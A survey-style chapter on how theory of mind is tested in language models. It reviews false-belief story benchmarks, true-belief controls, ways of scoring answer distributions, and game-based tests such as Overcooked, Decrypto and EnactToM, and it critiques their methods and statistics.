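Evaluators choose which episodes ToMnet learns from, but a language model has already been trained on text that outsiders usually can't inspect and that almost certainly includes the Sally-Anne story. The test also presents the scene differently, as a written story or a game log, and the model answers with a word, a sentence or an action.

Written tests can state facts that an observer would otherwise have to infer. A story says that Sally has left the room, whereas ToMnet had to infer from an actor's past behaviour how far it could see. The wording can also give the answer away, because writers mention details for a reason. A sentence such as "Sally doesn't know what happened while she was out" strongly suggests that she will make a mistake. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*,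 cite critics who argue that turning physical scenes into text biases language models' answers.

### Written stories and altered stories

In 2018 Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a program to generate short Sally-Anne stories and tested question-answering networks on them, asking memory and reality questions as well as belief questions. A year later Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel showed that a network could answer such questions from regularities in the stories, without tracking who had seen what. They built a replacement dataset, ToMi, that controlled for those regularities.

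Large language models then began to pass false-belief tests without any special training. Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. In the version of his paper published in 2024, each task consisted of eight matched stories, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks.

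Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small changes to the stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but is transparent, so anyone looking at it can see the popcorn. GPT-3 failed on altered stories like this one, which people find trivial. Ullman's stories are now also online, so a model that passes them today may have been trained on them.

To get around this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories following Ullman's principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without its reasoning step, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. They marked each model's explanation as well as its answer.

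All five models earned full marks on the ordinary first-order Sally-Anne stories. Only Grok 3 mini lost any marks on the second-order ones, where it once merged what two characters knew. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the story as a classic false-belief test, so the high scores may reflect recognition of the test.

The altered stories were more informative. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label, and then reads "nike shoes" on the box. Without its reasoning step, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and said that Jake had packed the box himself. Across five of the seven altered stories, Claude scored 70% without reasoning and 100% with it.

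No model solved the other two. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view, but every model answered "the chest". In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task".

De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the answer requires picturing the room. The models may also have recognised a familiar plot and given its usual answer. But the story is ambiguous, since it also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question doesn't specify whether he has looked around yet. Some people might well answer "the chest", and the study has no human answers for comparison. Adding the sentence "Adu looks around the room" would help to settle this,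 because a model that still answered "the chest" would be giving the familiar plot's usual answer.

These results may also be out of date, since developers have released stronger models that may pass stories GPT-5 failed.

### High false-belief scores with low true-belief scores

Another set of results shows why a false-belief score should be reported alongside a true-belief score. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

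| Model | False-belief questions (%) | True-belief questions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini went from mediocre to nearly perfect on the false-belief questions, but its overall average didn't change. An evaluator who looked only at the false-belief questions would have missed this. More effort made the model attribute false beliefs more readily, even to characters who had seen everything, which suggests a bias toward the usual answer to false-belief stories. More effort did help o1 on the true-belief questions, though it still got about half of them wrong.

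### Getting a distribution to score

All these tests mark a single answer right or wrong. To use the JSD, the evaluator needs the model's probability for every location, and there are three common ways to get it.

To score a model by token probabilities, the evaluator ends the prompt with "Sally will look in the" and reads the probabilities of the next word. Suppose "basket" gets 0.60 and "box" gets 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.92 and 0.08. The missing 0.35 went to other words, such as "woven" or "place", and rescaling treats it as if it would have split between the two containers in the same proportion. Some commercial services don't report token probabilities.

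Answer probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, because the reasoning has usually settled on one answer before the model responds. Suppose seven of ten chains of reasoning end in "basket" and three in "box", and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer the chain reached. The probability of "basket" averages about 0.70 over the ten chains, but after any single chain it is either 0.99 or 0.01.

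Token probabilities can also be used to compare whole predictions. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) did this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The partner started midway between the onions and the dishes. The researchers collected ten samples of what a partner might be thinking, five for each destination, and measured each sample's surprisal, which is higher when the observer model gives the text a lower probability. With each step the partner took toward the dishes, surprisal fell for the thoughts about dishes and rose for the thoughts about onions. This shows that the model's predictions shifted in the right direction, but the measure averages surprisal over the words of a text, so it doesn't give probabilities that add up to 1.

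In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. This works with any model, including one that reasons before answering, but the results are noisy. If a model gives a particular answer 70% of the time, that answer's share in 20 samples will often fall anywhere between 50% and 90%. Small samples also inflate the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

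The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, it gives them 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5. At zero it always picks the more likely answer. Evaluators commonly set the temperature to zero, and when they do, they learn nothing from asking the same question again.

**Stated probabilities.** The evaluator asks the model to state a probability for each location. The probabilities may not add up to 1 or match how the model behaves. Some models don't give them at all. In the inverse-planning study described below, Gemma 2 gave no probabilities in three of the five set-ups.

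Stated probabilities have a large advantage because they let the evaluator ask how sure the observer thinks the actor is. Token probabilities and repeated sampling only measure how sure the observer is of its own answer. In the two-box example, the actor's belief is (0.9, 0.1), and an actor that acts on it will look in box A. A perfect observer asked where the actor will look should therefore answer "box A" every time. Token probabilities and repeated sampling would both turn this into (1, 0), and the evaluator would mark the observer as overconfident.

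### Scoring a language model against an optimal observer

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to rival explanations of an agent's behaviour with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

The agent walks through seven rooms. One has a Chinese restaurant, one a Mexican restaurant and one a Japanese restaurant. At the start, the agent can see only the Chinese one. Restaurants are usually open, but the agent can't tell whether a restaurant is closed until that restaurant comes into view. In one episode, the agent walks past the Chinese restaurant until it can see the Japanese one, finds that restaurant closed, turns back and eats Chinese food.

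The explanations the models had to weigh are all about preferences, such as "likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican", so the resulting JSD doesn't measure error in a predicted belief. Belief still matters to the answer because the agent set out thinking the Japanese restaurant was probably open, and an observer that overlooks this can't explain the detour.

In the researchers' method, the language model uses separate queries to estimate how likely each action would be under each preference. An ordinary program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. In the episode with the closed restaurant, GPT-4o used this way assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct ranking, one of 20 possible explanations. When asked directly, it assigned 1.2%, less than the 5% that equal odds would give each explanation. With two other prompting methods, the model became more confident that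 the agent liked Chinese food best, which is what the agent ended up eating.

For a second study with ten episodes, the ideal observer assumed that the agent starts out 95% sure that each restaurant is open and moves at random 1% of the time. The researchers measured the models' distance from it by the JSD and the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √[½ Σₓ (√p(x) − √q(x))²]

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the JSD, obeys the triangle inequality. For similar distributions its square is almost the same as the JSD in nats. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the Hellinger distance is 0.325, whose square is 0.106, and the JSD is 0.102 nats. These are the results for GPT-4o:

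| How GPT-4o arrived at its probabilities | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, combined by a program | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| Separate estimates, combined by GPT-4o | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| All the steps in one query | 0.042 | 0.191 |
| Told only to think step by step | 0.109 | 0.324 |
| Asked directly | 0.112 | 0.317 |

The two measures agree on the order of all but the last two rows, which are too close together for their order to matter. The JSD values appear to be in nats, because some in the first study are smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, which would be impossible in bits.

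Dividing the problem into steps clearly brought GPT-4o closer to the ideal. GPT-3.5 was limited by its arithmetic. Its mean JSD was 0.113 when a program combined its estimates, but 0.212 when the model combined them itself, which was no better than when it answered directly. An evaluator who asks a weak model for probabilities may therefore be testing its arithmetic.

In a harder test, the method helped much less with false beliefs. On questions about the goals of someone searching an apartment, it raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 34.0% to 67.5%. When the searcher held a false belief, GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the method and 42.7% without it, while people scored 76.7%.

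### The cupboard test in Overcooked

Some evaluators have moved the test into games, where the observer has to work out from a log what each player saw. Sivakumaran and colleagues built such a test in Overcooked, with eight cupboards whose contents stay hidden until somebody opens them. Player One stores three ingredients in three of the cupboards and leaves. Player Two moves them to randomly chosen cupboards and leaves too. When Player One returns, a language model that has followed everything predicts where Player One will look for each ingredient. A separate question asks the model where the ingredients actually are.

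The researchers were testing ToM2Vec, their method for training a model to anticipate its partner. Two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. Before it acts, one copy produces ten vectors, and training pushes these toward vectors taken from the other copy's actual reasoning. The vectors can represent several possibilities at once, whereas a written guess tends to give only one. The other methods in the table include prompts that tell the model to consider its partner, and self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from three attempts.

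| Method | Where Player One will look | Where the ingredients are |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Prompt to consider the partner | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Self-consistency | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ToM2Vec | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The test used 50 seeds, and every score is a multiple of 0.02, so each seed probably counted as one pass or fail. If so, the untrained model passed 37 and ToM2Vec passed 44. If the two sets of runs are independent, a difference of seven has a p-value of about 0.07. The test would need about 120 seeds per method to have a good chance of confirming a real difference of that size. Fifty seeds are too few to distinguish ToM2Vec's 0.88 from scores of 0.82 or 0.86.

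If both methods were tested on the same 50 mazes of cupboards, a paired comparison would be more sensitive. If ToM2Vec passed all 37 that the untrained model passed, plus seven more, the p-value would be 0.016. The researchers used paired tests for their other results but reported none for this one. In any case, self-consistency reached the same score without any training.

ToM2Vec correctly identified where the ingredients were no more often than the untrained model did, but equal averages don't establish the claim that its gain reflects better theory of mind. The evaluator should count only the seeds on which the model also answered this reality question correctly. The test also has no true-belief control, so a program that always named the first cupboards would score 1.00.

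A different test gives ToM2Vec better support. At 300 moments in ordinary play, the model had to choose from six options what its partner thought the model was trying to do. The untrained model was right 41.7% of the time and ToM2Vec 52.3%. The correct answers came from asking the partner, which is also a language model, so they are only as reliable as its account of its own beliefs.

### The Smarties task in Decrypto

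The Smarties task tests false belief without moving an object. In the original version, a child opens a sweet box and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside, and what another child who hasn't opened the box would think.

Lupu and colleagues rebuilt it inside Decrypto, a word game in which two teammates know four secret keywords. One gives hints that point to some of them, and an opponent tries to work out which hint belongs to which keyword from the hints of earlier rounds. The researchers put three separate questions to the language model playing the opponent:

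- What do you think the keywords are?
- Here are the real keywords. What did you think they were before you saw them?
- Here are the real keywords. What would a second opponent, who hasn't seen them, think they are?

The test counted only the rounds in which the model's first answer was wrong. A model passed the weak version if its answer to the second or third question differed from the real keywords, and the strong version if that answer matched its own first answer. Most models scored highly on the weak version, but none scored above 10% on the strong one.

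Neither version measures false-belief reasoning very well. The weak version accepts any wrong answer, so a model could pass by knowing only that the opponent was ignorant. The strong version is too strict, because the model has to reproduce four freely chosen words without a record of its first guess. If it had an independent 56% chance of reproducing each word, it would get all four right only 10% of the time. Someone given the hints "lightning" and "Zeus" could reasonably guess "storm", "thunder" or "electricity", but a model that predicted "storm" for the second opponent would fail if its own guess had been "thunder". A fairer version would sample the model's first answer many times and compare that distribution with its prediction for the second opponent.

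The study's other experiment, in which the model giving the hints had to predict the opponent's guess, produced a clearer error. Every model tested except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that the opponent would find the right code on nearly every turn, although the real rate was about 52%. They did so even in the first round, when the opponent had no earlier hints to learn from and 24 codes were possible. This egocentric error persisted when the prompt stressed that the opponent didn't know the keywords. Llama, the exception, was an older and generally weaker model. The newest models in the study were o1 and Claude 3.7, so the result may well be out of date.

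### A simulator that tracks the beliefs

*BeliefNest* stages the Sally-Anne story in Minecraft and uses a simulator, rather than the language model, to track beliefs. The simulator keeps a separate copy of the world for each belief, including one for what the observer thinks Sally believes. When something changes, the simulator updates a copy only if the agent it belongs to could see the change. GPT-4o then receives a description of Sally's copy and an instruction to get a diamond from a chest, and writes a program that controls her.

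The predicted Sally opened the correct chest in all three conditions, but fixed rules had already worked out her belief, and GPT-4o only had to turn it into an action. The same is true of a second-order story about an ice cream van, in which John doesn't know that Mary has heard where the van went. These demonstrations show that the rules track beliefs correctly. To test the language model, an evaluator could give it the raw log of events and use the simulator's copies as the answer key.

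### Reporting a belief and acting on it

In most of these tests, researchers ask the model a question and mark its answer. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is too narrow. They distinguished literal theory of mind, the ability to say what another agent believes or will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose one's own actions accordingly, as the assistant in the key-door world had to.

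*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same tasks. Two to four agents, all running on the same language model, tidy a simulated house. Each has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. It spends 15 turns on other chores before telling anyone. By then a second agent has guessed cabinet 40, and a third has put the frame there.

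In EnactToM, the functional score is the share of tasks in which the agents get the house into the required physical state. For the literal score, each agent answers questions at the end, such as what a teammate would report about whether a cabinet is open. Most of these questions are about who knows a fact, so EnactToM isn't strictly a false-belief test, though false beliefs do arise during play.

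On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, and none completed any task in all three of its attempts. The contrast between 45.0% and 0.0% is striking but uneven, because the first figure is an average over single attempts and the second requires three successes in a row. The averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results, allow a like-for-like comparison:

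| | Standard tasks completed (%) | Standard belief questions (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Hard belief questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| All three attempts | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 16.4 |

The gap between accuracy on the belief questions and task completion is still large on the hard tasks. There is no such gap on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. The models also did much better on the belief questions for the hard tasks than on those for the standard ones. The hard tasks may have come with easier questions, which would account for part of the gap.

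A score of zero is also less surprising than it looks. A model that completes 5% of tasks on a single attempt has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of completing a typical task three times in a row. The percentages and their standard errors are consistent with 40 tasks in each group, not the full 150, and zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Other reasons why the agents might fail

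Juneja and colleagues ruled out one cause of failure, that the agents can't find or move things. They ran every candidate task with all the private information revealed and discarded those the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even with full information. A planning program also confirmed that some sequence of actions and messages leads to the goal.

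The planner has access to every agent's secrets, though, so its plan shows only that a fully informed coordinator could solve the task. Separate agents might not be able to find the same plan without agreeing on one beforehand. Revealing the secrets also removes both the need to track beliefs and the need to communicate. An agent might know what information its teammates lack and still fail because it runs out of messages.

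Small mistakes also add up. If a task requires nine correct decisions and a model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it will complete the task in 13% of attempts and has about a 1 in 400 chance of completing it three times in a row. A belief question requires only one correct answer, and the agent gives it at the end, after reading every message. It had to make the decisions earlier, when it had read fewer messages.

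The way the tasks were chosen lowers the scores further. The researchers kept tasks that a target model had failed with partial information, and showed the program that writes the tasks mostly examples of earlier failures, so a low score for that model is partly a result of the selection. Selection can't fully explain the low scores, because Gemini Pro and o3 weren't among the models used to choose the examples, and Gemini Pro still fell from 39.2% on the standard tasks to 6.7% on the hard ones. For three of the seven models, some runs were missing and counted as failures.

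The researchers read the logs of 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knows what. Some of their examples have other possible explanations. In one, an agent opens a fridge and doesn't tell the others. Only the physical state of the house counts toward the functional score, so the silence can't have caused the failure. In another, the group wants a fridge open, but an agent closes it because its private goal is to have it closed. The agent may have understood its teammates and preferred its own goal.

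An evaluator could separate these causes by pausing an episode just before a decision that depends on what a teammate believes. The evaluator then asks one copy of the model what the teammate believes, lets a second copy act, and tells a third what the teammate believes before it acts. The evaluator repeats this in a matched episode in which the teammate saw the change. If the first copy's answer differs between the two episodes but the second copy's action doesn't, the model can report the belief but isn't using it. If the third copy fails too, the difficulty lies in planning or communication.
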